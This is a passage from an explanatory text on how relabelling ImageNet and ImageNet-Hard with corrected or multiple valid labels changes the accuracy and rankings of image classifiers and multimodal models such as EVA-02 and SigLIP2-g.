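The top two models keep their ranks, but SigLIP2-g overtakes EfficientNetV2. The language models gain the most, probably because they rely less on ImageNet's training labels and so have had less chance to learn the patterns in them. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) warn that such models' scores also depend heavily on how researchers convert their written answers into classes.

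EVA-02 gains almost nothing overall because it gets credit for naming other objects in a picture but loses nearly as much for matching wrong labels. Its scores imply that it gave the original label for at least a third of the 4,150 images where ReImageNet's annotators had found only other classes. EVA-02 seems to have learned some of ImageNet's labelling errors, much as Northcutt and colleagues suggested large models do.

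Adding valid answers to a test set without removing wrong ones can exaggerate the rise in a model's accuracy. In Guo's test on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when additional answers were accepted and the original label still counted as correct. Guo then accepted only the classes in ReImageNet and left out images with none. On the remaining images, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance. The new labels made 26% of the model's previously wrong answers correct and 13% of its previously correct answers wrong. No model in the top ten moved more than two places in the ranking.

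Corrections can matter more when researchers compare different kinds of model. Guo compared 22 models that match pictures with text to ordinary classifiers with similar ImageNet accuracy. The picture-and-text models scored 3.7 points lower than expected on ImageNet-Hard's original answers, but 2.1 points higher than expected on the corrected ones. But many of those corrections came from two AI models that Guo used as judges. On the half of the benchmark that people had relabelled, the corrections reduced the picture-and-text models' shortfall from 12.5 to 8.4 points.

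An answer set gives full credit for any accepted class, even if few people would choose it, so it can't replace a comparison with people's votes. It also doesn't test whether a model recognises every object in a picture. To test objects one at a time, Volkov and colleagues made 38,628 crops that each contain one labelled object. EVA-02's accuracy was 91.4% on whole images but 77.8% on the crops. SigLIP2-g scored lower on whole images (89.0%) but slightly higher on the crops (78.9%). Cropping also removes some of the surrounding scene, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the models failed to recognise those objects in the full pictures.
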